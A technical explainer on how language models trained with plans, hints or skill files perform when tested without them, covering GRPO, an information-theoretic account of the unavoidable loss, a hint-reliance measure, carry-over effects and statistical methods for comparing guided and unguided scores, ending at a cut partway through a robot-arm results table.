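# Dependence on guidance at inference time: training a model with plans, hints or skills and testing it without them

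## What it means for a trained model to depend on guidance

Dependence on guidance is a weakness that a language model can acquire in training. Guidance here means text or other input from outside the model that helps it with a task, such as a plan, a hint or a file of instructions. Developers add guidance during training because the model then succeeds more often, and it learns from its successes. If the guidance is missing when people later use the model, it may do worse than it did with guidance, and sometimes worse than if it had been trained without any.

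Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, trained small language models to answer questions by searching the web. When a model failed every attempt at a training question, they let it try again with a plan in its input, a list of actions that lead to the answer. They tested the models without plans. One model, Qwen3-4B, initially scored 15.5% on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants. It scored 25.2% after ordinary training without plans and 35.9% after training with the full method. The full method includes a step that uses successes achieved with a plan to update how the model behaves without one. When the researchers left out that step but still trained with plans, the model scored 22.3%, slightly lower than after ordinary training.

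That last gap is only three questions on a test of about a hundred, too small to support much of a conclusion. On two other benchmarks, the same agent scored higher than ordinary training (21.8% against 12.1% on WebWalkerQA, 21% against 18% on XBench). It scored 14 to 18 points below the full method on each of the three benchmarks, a gap that is harder to dismiss. The plans had helped during training, but much of that help did not show in the finished agent. However, all of these scores come from tests without a plan, so they don't show how well the agent would have done with one.

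### Training, and the kinds of guidance

A model's prompt is the text it receives before it writes. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example answers and adjust it so that those answers become more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a reward marks each one as good or bad, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the good ones. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

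Much of the work on guidance uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts, often eight, for each problem. It gives each rollout an advantage, (r − r̄)/σ, where r is the rollout's reward and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage.

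If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If none succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ji and colleagues point out that drawing more samples does not help if the model cannot reach the answer at all. The main reason to use guidance in reinforcement learning is that it produces some successes on problems that would otherwise yield none.

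One form of guidance is a plan, a list of steps for the task. SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs in real software, keeps a plan in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before any request. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reduces that plan to four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it, and validate the patch. A plan is external if someone other than the model wrote it, and self-written if the model produced it in an earlier turn and then received it back as input.

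A hint is partial help with one problem. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) shows the prompt for a question with and without a hint, and the only difference is a line of "key information" between the instructions and the question. Hints vary widely in how much they reveal. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) uses three tiers, from abstract pointers to concrete solution steps, and some researchers supply the entire worked solution.

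Skill files hold reusable instructions for a whole class of tasks. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with a library of these files. Some give general advice on exploring and keeping track of the goal, while others cover a single category of task. A label is much shorter. It is a tag on a document that marks, for example, where the text came from.

A scaffold, the program that supplies a model with prompts and tools and runs it as an agent, can also guide the model even when the prompt contains no plan. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) call this implicit planning, meaning that the scaffold's conventions shape how the model breaks up the work, when it stops exploring and starts acting, and what it does after a failure.

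### Four scores and a control

To find out whether a model depends on its guidance, a tester needs to score the model on the same tasks with and without the guidance, both before and after training. The starting model scores B0 without guidance and B1 with it, and the trained model scores T0 without guidance and T1 with it.

A fifth score, C0, comes from a separate model, the unguided control. This model is trained from the same starting model, on the same tasks and with the same budget, but without the guidance. It is also tested without guidance.

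Suppose, with invented numbers, that B0 = 40, B1 = 55, T0 = 62, T1 = 80 and C0 = 66. Four differences matter.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal drop | T1 − T0 | 80 − 62 = 18 | How much the trained model loses if the guidance goes |
| Gain over the starting model | T0 − B0 | 62 − 40 = 22 | Whether training improved unguided work at all |
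| Gain over the control | T0 − C0 | 62 − 66 = −4 | Whether guidance in training paid off for unguided use |
| Added dependence | (T1 − T0) − (B1 − B0) | 18 − 15 = 3 | How much of the removal drop came from training |

The untrained model already scored 15 points higher with the plan than without it (55 against 40), so training added only 3 points to the 18-point removal drop (from 80 to 62). Training raised the score by 25 points with the plan and by 22 without it. The carry-over, the part of what the model learned with guidance that remains when the guidance is removed, was therefore nearly complete.

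But guided training was the wrong choice for this model if its users will have no plan, because the control gained 26 points and the guided model gained only 22. Low added dependence doesn't rule this out, because added dependence measures only the gap between two scores of one model, and both scores can be lower than another kind of training would have made them. If the plan will stay in the prompt, the score of 80 is the relevant one, and the removal drop matters only as a measure of what happens if the plan is missing.

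Thangarajah and colleagues report all four scores for a coding agent that writes its own plan. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 576 successful runs, each with a planning phase before the work, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Before training, the model solved 42.8% of the issues without writing a plan first and 48.2% with one. After training, it solved 52.8% and 55.8%. The removal drop shrank from 5.4 points to 3.0, so added dependence was −2.4 points. The model needed the plan slightly less after training, even though every training example contained one. The difference amounts to 12 of the 500 issues, and it would take the statistical tests described under measurement to tell whether that is more than chance. There is also no C0, because both of the training sets they compared contain plans.

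A model that does worse when its guidance is removed can be either better or worse than a control trained without guidance. In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested SkillRL, an earlier method that trains agents with a library of skills, on household chores in the text game ALFWorld. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 71.9% of the tasks with its skills and 47.4% without them, while one trained with plain GRPO, without skills, completed 67.9%. A developer who could not supply the skills would have lost about 20 points by training with them. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 91.4% with skills, 84.8% without them and 71.7% for plain GRPO. Removing the skills still lowered the score by almost 7 points, but the model then scored 13 points higher than the GRPO model.

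Plain GRPO is an imperfect control here because SkillRL also includes supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The results for PATS, the researchers' own method, show how much a similar warm-up can matter. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.7% when tested without skills, 12.9 points above plain GRPO. A control with the same warm-up but no skills during reinforcement learning scored 73.6%, which reduced the gain to 7.1 points. Nearly half of the apparent benefit therefore came from something other than the guidance during reinforcement learning.

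Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found a starker example in mathematics. They trained models to match the token-by-token predictions of a teacher, a frozen copy of the same model that could read a worked solution the students never saw. The teacher wrote nothing itself and only scored the students' answers. Some of the students improved a great deal. But in the setting with the largest gains, students whose teacher saw only the problem did even better, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 at 8 billion. The gain varied with the teacher's thinking mode, a prompt setting that enables a separate block for reasoning before the answer. It was largest when thinking mode was on for the teacher and off for the students. If the students had been compared only with the starting model, the gain would have seemed to come from the solutions.

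The general setting is older than language models. Vapnik and Vashist described it in 2009 as learning using privileged information, in which the learner has explanations of the examples during training but not at test time. In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) defined the aim as building a classifier that outperforms one built on the ordinary inputs alone, which means comparing T0 with C0.

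### What dependence is easily confused with

When a model's score drops after guidance is removed, this often just shows that the guidance is good. In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) subtract an agent's success rate without a skill from its success rate with it, and take any positive result to indicate skill dependence. They use this difference to steer training towards unguided success, and it is workable for that purpose, but it is too broad a test of dependence. Before Thangarajah and colleagues trained their coding model, a plan from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised its score from 42.8% to 57.8%. Removing the plan would therefore lower the score by 15 points, even though no training had taught the model to rely on one.

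The problem is worst where the guidance contains most of the answer. Qiu and Agarwal gave an untrained 4-billion-parameter model the worked solutions to problems it had failed in twelve attempts, and its accuracy rose from 1.1% to 64.2%, so a gap this large can exist without any training. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained with full hints scored 95.2 with a hint and 33.6 without, a removal drop of almost 62 points. The paper's new method, which offers hints only after the model has failed unaided, scored 93.8 with hints and 38.4 without, a drop of about 55 points. If both models started from the same checkpoint, as is usual for a baseline, the value of the hints to the untrained model cancels out when the two drops are compared. The 6-point difference is then a fairer measure of what the training method changed than either drop alone.

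Subtracting B1 − B0 from the loss addresses this. Lu and colleagues trained one version of their ALFWorld agent with the full set of skill files throughout, and its score fell 12.3 points when they removed the files. The untrained model had scored 17.6% without the files and 23.8% with them, a difference of 6.2 points, so about half of the loss was dependence added by training.

Added dependence is measured relative to the starting model, so it leaves out any dependence that model may already have. When Liu and colleagues removed the standard plan from SWE-agent's system prompt, all four models they tested solved fewer issues. The losses were small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and large for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had trained none of these models, but they suspect that earlier training had taught the models parts of the plan's workflow.

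Forgetting can also look like dependence, because either can make a trained model score lower than the model it came from. Ji and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 22.3% to 11.7% on GAIA after ordinary reinforcement learning, which included no plans for the model to depend on. In another comparison, Qwen3-4B scored 29.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, after supervised fine-tuning on search tasks and 35.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Restoring the guidance helps distinguish forgetting from dependence, because a dependent model recovers, while a model that has lost an ability usually stays weak. This check can mislead if the guidance happens to supply what the model forgot, which is another reason to train a control.

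Format problems can also be confused with dependence on guidance. A model that can still do a task may fail because its prompt looks unfamiliar or because the surrounding program cannot read its output. Thangarajah and colleagues tested SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, a coding model trained in a scaffold called OpenHands. It solved 52.6% of issues in OpenHands but only 8.4% in another scaffold, OpenCode. Most of its OpenCode runs contained no action that the scaffold could parse, because the model wrote its tool calls (its requests to run a command or open a file) in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they removed the bug-reproduction step from SWE-agent's plan. In 349 of 497 runs, DeepSeek-R1 began to write its tool calls as plain text, and many of those runs ended early after repeated errors.

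A removal test should therefore remove only the guidance. Shi and colleagues delete the skills from the prompt and leave the task description, history, current observation, required action format and sampling settings unchanged. Counting unreadable outputs separately from wrong ones takes little effort and catches most of the remaining confounds. If performance still drops by more than it did for the untrained model, training has added dependence, which needs to be explained by how the model learned.

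## Why skill learned with guidance may not carry over

A language model assigns probabilities to answers based on everything in its input. With guidance such as a plan in the prompt, it uses p(answer | task, guidance), the probability of an answer given both the task and the guidance, and without guidance it uses p(answer | task). If every training example includes guidance, the training objective contains only p(answer | task, guidance), so the model is never trained directly on p(answer | task).

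*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning with guidance raises the average reward of attempts made with guidance, while the developer wants to raise the average reward of attempts made without it. The paper gives a toy example in which the best policy for the guided prompt is useless under the original prompt. Some developers leave the guidance tokens out of the loss so that the model does not learn to imitate them. This does not solve the problem, because the model still reads the guidance while it produces every token that counts toward the loss.

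A neural network uses the same weights whether or not the input includes a plan, so training it with plans usually changes how it behaves without them. All carry-over from purely guided training comes through these shared weights. A lookup table with one row per input would have no carry-over, because training would change the row for "task plus plan" and leave the row for "task" as it was. In a neural network, the training objective does not determine how large the effect on unguided behaviour is, or even whether it helps.

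The reward also does not distinguish successes that depend on guidance from those that don't. Lin and colleagues point out that in GRPO all the rollouts for a task usually have the same kind of prompt. If every prompt contains a skill file, a rollout that succeeded only because of the file gets the same advantage as one that would have succeeded without it.

The mismatch can also occur in reverse, when a model trained to work without guidance is tested with it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, trained models to reproduce without guidance what a guided teacher would write. In 8 of 14 set-ups, restoring the guidance made the trained model less accurate. The training had constrained only the unguided output, so this result is a reason to constrain the guided output too.

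### What an ideal model would lose

Some loss can remain even for a model that learns perfectly. Let X be the task, R the guidance and Y the correct answer. As in supervised fine-tuning, let the loss be −log of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The best possible guided model then has an average loss of H(Y | X, R), which is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the answer when both the task and the guidance are known.

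The best possible unguided model cannot see R, so it has to average over the guidance that might have accompanied the task:

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

Its average loss is H(Y | X). The extra loss from working without guidance is therefore

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R) = I(Y; R | X)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between answer and guidance, given the task. It measures how much uncertainty about the answer the guidance removes beyond what the task already removes. Suppose a customer asks which of two warehouses holds a part, each is equally likely, and a note in the prompt gives the location. A model that sees the note can reach a loss of zero. Without the note, the model does best by giving each warehouse a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. More training cannot lower that loss.

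A real model usually does worse than the ideal one. If q(y | x) is its actual unguided prediction, its average loss splits into three parts:

unguided loss = H(Y | X, R) + I(Y; R | X) + average KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The entropy H(Y | X, R) would remain even with the guidance. The mutual information is the part due to the missing information, and the KL term is the part due to a shortfall in skill. Training can reduce only the KL term, and purely guided training does not optimize for it.

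The same quantity appears when a model learns by distillation from a guided copy of itself, as in Qiu and Agarwal's set-up with worked solutions. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the student can at best match the average of the teacher's predictions over all the solutions the teacher might have read. The remaining loss is exactly the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the solution. The averaged prediction is also at least as uncertain as the teacher's predictions typically are, so imitating a well-informed teacher can make the student's predictions more uncertain.

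*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent result and links it to a failure seen in training. The student's accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. Over 100 steps, the student increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that was not in its input. In one answer, it worked out a result, wrote that the reference solution contradicted that result, and began rechecking its work.

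They attribute this to the gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. The mutual information does not depend on the student's weights, so it has no effect on the gradient averaged over all possible solutions. But each training example still moves the student towards the particular solution its teacher was given. These effects cancel out on average, but they do not shrink as the student improves, and eventually they outweigh the useful part of the signal. The student then begins to learn associations between particular problems and their solutions. The decomposition of the loss is proven, but this explanation of the decline is a hypothesis that fits the timing.

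### Missing facts and missing skill

Guidance may contain facts that the task does not, such as the layout of a customer's database. If the layout differs between customers, the guidance has positive mutual information with the answer, and some loss is unavoidable. If the layout is always the same, the model can store it in its weights. Guidance that never varies, such as a fixed system prompt, has no mutual information with the answer, because an ideal model trained on the tasks would already take it into account. Wang and colleagues note that their fixed prompts cause no unavoidable loss of this kind. A model that still does badly without such a prompt has failed to learn something it could have.

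The model could have worked out other guidance itself. The advice to factor the left-hand side of an equation follows from the equation, so an ideal model with unlimited time to compute would gain nothing from it. Most hints in mathematics are like this, because the problem determines the answer, and a model that does worse without them lacks the skill to work them out. But the problem does not determine which of several valid routes a written solution takes. A student that has to match a teacher token by token can therefore be unable to match the teacher's wording and method, even when it could find the right answer.

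Comparing weaker and stronger models is one way to tell the two kinds of loss apart, because greater ability can make up for a missing hint but not for a missing fact. Hossain and colleagues cut off a model's attempts at mathematics problems at various points and let the model continue with or without a reference solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, a 1.7-billion-parameter model recovered in 37% of continuations without the solution and 77% with it. A 4-billion-parameter model recovered in 50% and 67%, respectively. An unrelated solution helped neither model. When the original attempt had been correct, the reference solution added only 4 percentage points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger.

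The researchers also removed the final answer from the solution and looked only at problems where it did not appear elsewhere in the text. The remaining reasoning raised the smaller model's score by 13 points and the larger model's by 1 point. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that the larger model could already supply most of that reasoning itself. Its gain from the full solution came mainly from being able to read the answer.

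*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, similarly attributes the harm to information that the student cannot reconstruct rather than to self-distillation itself. It adds that a teacher that already has the answer stops hesitating, so the student has no deliberation to learn from.

However, guidance can teach a model nothing even when the model could solve the task alone. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a toy task in which a model writes a string of bits and succeeds if they are all the same. The student starts by choosing each bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's attempt and predicts that bit at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote the string itself.

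But the student cannot know its last bit in advance. Given only what the student can see, the teacher's predictions average out to an even chance of 0 or 1 at every position. The student already predicts this, so training changes nothing. A model could solve the task without hidden information by writing any first bit and repeating it, but the student could not copy the teacher's method. Developers choosing guidance therefore need to ask whether the model could have taken the guided steps on its own, as well as whether it could have solved the task.

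### Hint reliance

In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much a model depends on a single hint. They compare two hints for a problem that involves x² − 5x + 6. One suggests factoring the expression, which the model might have thought of anyway. The other gives the factors, (x − 2)(x − 3), so the model doesn't have to work out the key step. Both may lead to correct rollouts, but those that follow the second hint are likely to depend on it more.

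For a rollout τ on a problem q with a hint h, they define hint reliance as

ρ(τ) = log p(τ | q, h) − log p(τ | q)

The reliance ρ(τ) of a rollout τ is zero if the model is equally likely to write the rollout with or without the hint, and large if the rollout is much more likely with it. The hint's overall reliance, ρ, is the average of ρ(τ) over correct rollouts sampled with the hint. Measuring it takes no new sampling, because the researchers run the model over each of these rollouts twice, with and without the hint in the input, and record the probabilities.

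Reliance is related to the success rates. Let p_h be the probability that the model succeeds with the hint and p the probability that it succeeds without it. The probability of any particular correct rollout is the probability of succeeding at all, times the share of successes that this rollout makes up. With P_h(τ | correct) and P(τ | correct) for those shares with and without the hint,

ρ(τ) = log [p_h · P_h(τ | correct)] − log [p · P(τ | correct)]

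= log(p_h / p) + log [P_h(τ | correct) / P(τ | correct)]

Averaging over the correct guided rollouts turns the last term into a KL divergence:

ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL(P_h(· | correct) ‖ P(· | correct))

Reliance therefore has two sources. The log ratio is large if the hint makes success much more likely, and the KL term is large if the hint changes which correct solutions the model writes. Since a KL divergence is never negative, ρ is at least log(p_h / p), and rearranging gives a lower bound on unguided success:

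p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

Suppose a model solves a problem 50% of the time with a hint and 5% of the time without it, and the KL term is 1. Then ρ = log(0.5 / 0.05) + 1 = 2.30 + 1 = 3.30. The lower bound on the unguided success rate is 0.5 × exp(−3.30), or about 0.018. The true rate, 0.05, is higher than the bound by a factor of e because the KL term is 1.

Agrawal and colleagues prove an exact version of this relationship. If the guided model can produce every rollout that the unguided model can, the average of exp(−ρ(τ)) over correct guided rollouts equals p / p_h, or 0.1 in the example. They weight each guided rollout by exp(−ρ(τ)) so that training optimizes for unguided success. With this weighting, the less often a model solves a problem without help, the less credit its guided successes receive on average, and developers add guidance for the problems it rarely solves.

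### What hint reliance can and cannot show

Low reliance guarantees that success carries over to the unguided prompt. If the guided success rate is 0.5 and reliance is 0.1, the model must succeed without the hint at least 45% of the time. But such a model barely needed the hint. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts unaided and a hint raises that to one in two, reliance is at least log 500, or 6.2, however good the hint is. The guaranteed success rate can never exceed the model's current unguided success rate, so it is close to zero on the hardest problems.

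A model can have high reliance and still succeed often without guidance. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem half the time without help, using algebra in 99 of every 100 successes and geometry in the other. With a hint to draw a diagram, it still succeeds half the time, but every success uses geometry. If its geometric solutions look the same with and without the hint, reliance is log 100, or 4.6. The bound then guarantees only a 0.5% success rate without the hint, although the true rate is 50%.

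Even the wording of a rollout can raise reliance on the hint. Xia and colleagues found that when they introduced a hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you", the model began its answers with "Given the hint". The model is unlikely to write that opening when it has no hint, even if the mathematics after it would be the same. They now add the hint after the question with no introductory phrase.

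In practice, Xia and colleagues also divide each rollout's reliance by its length in tokens, so that long rollouts do not appear more dependent just because many small differences add up. The bound does not hold for this adjusted reliance. If the rollouts in the first example were each 1,000 tokens long, their adjusted reliance would be 0.0033, and the formula would give a minimum unguided success rate of 0.498, about ten times the true rate. The adjusted measure can still help rank hints, and Xia and colleagues use it to train a model that writes them.

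Finally, reliance describes the model before the update, because the probabilities in the formula come from the current weights. Training on the guided rollouts then changes those weights. If training raised the guided success rate in the example from 0.5 to 0.9 and left the unguided rate at 0.05, the log ratio would grow from 2.30 to 2.89. If both rates rose in proportion, the ratio would stay the same. The derivation doesn't show which of these will happen, so a developer has to measure reliance again after training to find out.

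### Why carry-over often happens anyway

Guided training often improves unguided work, even though the training objective does not include it. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to finish problems from the opening of a correct solution. Training only on problems with these openings substantially improved the model's performance on the same problems without them. They call this back-generalisation, because practice at later steps changes what the model does at the start. The strategies the model learned often differed from those in the openings, so it was not simply memorising them.

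They also prove that, under certain conditions, a model that does best on a mixture of guided and unguided problems also does best on the unguided ones. The openings given as guidance must come from correct solutions, and some model of the kind being trained must be able to produce those solutions in full. A model that can solve the whole problem can also finish it from partway through, but a model may be able to finish a solution that it could never have started. The theorem is about the best possible model, which training may not reach.

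Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) suggest in *POPE* how training with guidance can help a model solve a problem from the start without it. They picture a solution as a path through a series of states. The model can reach the answer fairly reliably from some intermediate states, but on a hard problem it almost never gets to them unaided. Guidance puts the model in one of these states, and reinforcement learning teaches it to continue from there. After that, the unguided model only has to reach a state from which it has already learned to succeed, instead of discovering a whole solution.

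This works only if the unguided model can reach such states. Qu and colleagues argue that this is more likely with reasoning models, because they often restate what they have been given, check earlier steps and go back to try again. A guided rollout that does this passes through states close to the original problem, some of which the model could also reach without help.

The researchers tested the idea by changing the instructions that accompanied a partial solution. The standard instructions asked the model to study the partial solution and complete it. The modified ones told it to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to it. If overlap between guided and unguided states matters, the modified instructions should reduce carry-over. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with the modified instructions solved more problems with guidance than the other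 model, but fewer without it. On one problem the researchers examined closely, the model trained with the standard instructions used several ideas from the partial solution in its unguided answer, while the other model took a different approach.

The mathematics of hint reliance is consistent with this account. The log probability of a rollout is a sum over its tokens, so reliance is too. If a model writes out the key step from a hint, that step may be very improbable without the hint, but the rest of the rollout may add little reliance because an unguided model given the same text has the same information. The unguided model then only has to produce that one step itself. If the guided model uses the step without writing it out, every later line may depend on information that is missing from the unguided model's context.

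POPE also produced higher overall scores than ordinary reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems that it almost never solved. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 0.6% to 13.6% with ordinary training and to 15.5% with POPE. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 32.9% of the problems after ordinary training and 42.5% after POPE. The POPE model also did better on competition problems outside the training set. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, it scored 37.8% on a single attempt, against 31.0% for ordinary training.

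However, POPE trains on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems, so its objective includes success without guidance. Its scores show that guidance can help when the model also practises without it, but they don't show that guided training is enough on its own. The test with modified instructions is stronger evidence for the mechanism, although those instructions also changed how the model wrote its solutions, which could have affected how well the skill carried over in other ways.

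Carry-over also seems to depend on model size. Agrawal and colleagues found that with models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, methods that trained on guided prompts without correcting for the guidance did worse than plain GRPO. Small models may be less able to connect what they do with a hint to what they do without one, but the comparison does not show whether this is the cause.

A larger model can also fail to benefit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, with hints on how to set up each one. The setup can be worked out from the problem, so the hints supplied skill rather than missing facts. During training, the measure of setup claims in the model's work rose from 55% to 92%. But on 87 hard problems not used in training, the model scored only 0.01 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than one trained without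 hints (95% interval −0.01 to 0.03). Plain reinforcement learning had raised the score from 0.16 to 0.26.

That experiment was small, with one run using the hints, at most 60 updates and about two visits to each problem. It also tested whether the skill carried over to new problems, which is harder than solving the training problems without their hints. Yang acknowledges that we cannot tell from it whether this method of supplying hints failed or whether knowledge supplied in training does not transfer in this way at all.

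## Measuring what is lost when the guidance is removed

Theory does not predict how much a particular model will lose without its guidance, so the developer has to measure it. A full test needs all five scores defined earlier: the starting model without and with guidance (B0 and B1), the trained model without and with it (T0 and T1), and the unguided control (C0). A model's guided and unguided runs should differ only in the guidance, and a difference in score counts only if it is larger than chance would produce.

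### Setting up the test

The developer starts by writing down what guidance the model will receive in use, because each case needs a different test. A customer-service agent might lose its plan altogether, get one for only some requests, or get plans from a cheaper model than the one that wrote the training plans. The wording of the unguided prompt also matters. In *Agent Skills Matter* (2026), the skill stays installed in the no-skill condition, and the prompt orders the agent not to open it. That order is an extra rule the agent would not have to follow if it had never had the skill, so someone who intends to delete a skill file should test with the file deleted.

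The guided and unguided runs should also have the same tasks, sampling settings and budget, meaning the number of attempts, steps and tokens the model may use. If the model writes its own plan, the planning tokens should count towards the budget, because otherwise the guided runs get more tokens for reasoning. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 published skill files on 50 web-development projects. They kept the project files, agent program, task order, sampling settings and automatic checks the same in every condition. They also reset the workspace before each run and ran every combination three times.

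Averaging several answers per question is a better way to reduce noise in the scores than making the model's sampling less random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against less random sampling because it changes the behaviour under test and can make the scores noisier. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scoring and questions of evenly spread difficulty, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score. The total reduction cannot exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

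The developer then runs every condition on the same tasks and keeps the result for each task as well as the totals. T1 is worth measuring even if the model will never receive guidance again, because without T1 the developer can't distinguish a model that depends on its plan from one that learned little.

Finally, the developer repeats the test at several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Shi and colleagues did this for an agent trained with PATS on the household tasks of ALFWorld. PATS keeps a small library of written advice for each type of task, which a separate model expands, revises or shortens according to the agent's recent success rate on that type. The agent learns by GRPO from attempts made with this advice, and the developer discards the library before deployment.

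One experiment measured how much a separate, fixed library of 55 skills helped the agent at five checkpoints. The library raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points before reinforcement learning began, 5.0 points after 10 steps, 6.7 after 20, 3.5 after 30 and 2.1 after 40. Compared with the start of training, the agent would have seemed to need the skills more if tested only at step 20, but less if tested only at step 40. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each checkpoint was tested on only about 30 tasks, drawn from whatever the agent was training on at the time.

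### How large a drop has to be

Suppose a trained model attempts 500 tasks once with a plan and once without, with these results:

| | Solved without the plan | Failed without the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the plan** | 290 | 110 | 400 |
| **Failed with the plan** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Total** | 310 | 190 | 500 |

The model solves 80% of the tasks with the plan and 62% without it, a removal drop of 18 points. Only the 130 tasks with different outcomes affect the size of the drop. Let b be the number solved only with the plan, c the number solved only without it, and n the number of tasks. Score each task +1 if only the guided run succeeded, −1 if only the unguided run did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the drop:

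drop = (b − c)/n = (110 − 20)/500 = 0.18

Miller recommends computing the standard error from such task-by-task differences. For right-or-wrong results, to a very close approximation, his formula becomes

SE = (1/n) · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) = (1/500) · √(130 − 90²/500) ≈ 0.0213

The 95% interval has a margin of 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 4.2 points, so it runs from 13.8 to 22.2 points. If the developer had kept only the two totals and treated them as unrelated samples, the margin would have been 5.5 points. Pairing narrows the interval because the same tasks tend to be hard in both conditions.

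The same method works for added dependence, if the developer computes it task by task from all four scores.

Published papers rarely give results for each task, but readers can still estimate a rough margin of error for the difference between two scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is one model's score and n is the number of tasks. For scores near 50% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a margin of two standard errors is about 4.4 points.

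The removal drop for Thangarajah and colleagues' coding agent shrank from 5.4 points to 3.0 during training. By this rule, the first drop is just large enough to rule out chance and the second is not. Added dependence was −2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 6.2 if the errors in the two drops are independent. Training may therefore have raised dependence, lowered it or left it unchanged. With one run per task, distinguishing a change of 2.4 points from zero would take more than 3,000 tasks.

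Repeating runs is often easier than finding new tasks. Wang found that randomness in the models' answers usually contributes more to the error of a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. In one comparison of two training runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with a single checkpoint from each run, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results for each issue over five consecutive checkpoints. This is another reason to save several checkpoints, although averaging is only safe where the scores have stopped changing quickly.

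Some tasks are also related, such as several bugs in the same code repository. Treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

Testing many conditions also raises the risk of false alarms. Five scores allow ten pairwise comparisons. If there were no true differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be about 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing by question. A developer can also avoid much of the problem by choosing the main comparison in advance, usually T0 against C0 if users will have no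 guidance.

Before comparing two conditions, it helps to evaluate one of them more than once to see how much its score varies by chance. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) did this with models that plan a robot's movements. On one benchmark, an unmodified model scored between 58% and 84% depending on the evaluation's random seed, while the largest effect of any change to the models was 4.9 points.

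These intervals treat the trained model as fixed, so they don't cover the randomness of training. Shi and colleagues trained a variant of PATS that could add advice but not revise or remove it. Over three training runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agents bought the right product 57.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24.3 points, and the rate was only 29.6% in one run. The full method varied by only 0.2 points on the same benchmark, so the number of training runs a developer needs depends heavily on the method.

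### A control with the same training budget

Guided training often follows ordinary training, and the extra updates alone might improve the model. Dai, He and colleagues (*JEPA-ICL*, 2026) separated the two effects for a model that controls a robot arm. The guidance was a demonstration, a recording of another run of the same task. They trained the model for 30,000 updates without demonstrations, then for 10,000 more in which 80% of the samples included one. As a control, they gave a copy 10,000 extra updates without demonstrations. They tested both on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with changes such as different cameras, lighting and layouts.

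| Training | Demonstration at test? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 updates without demonstrations | No | 73.2% |
| 40,000 updates without demonstrations | No | 73.5% |
| 30,000 without, then 10,000 mostly with | No | 74.0% |
| 30,000 without, then 10,000 mostly with | Yes | 75.2% |

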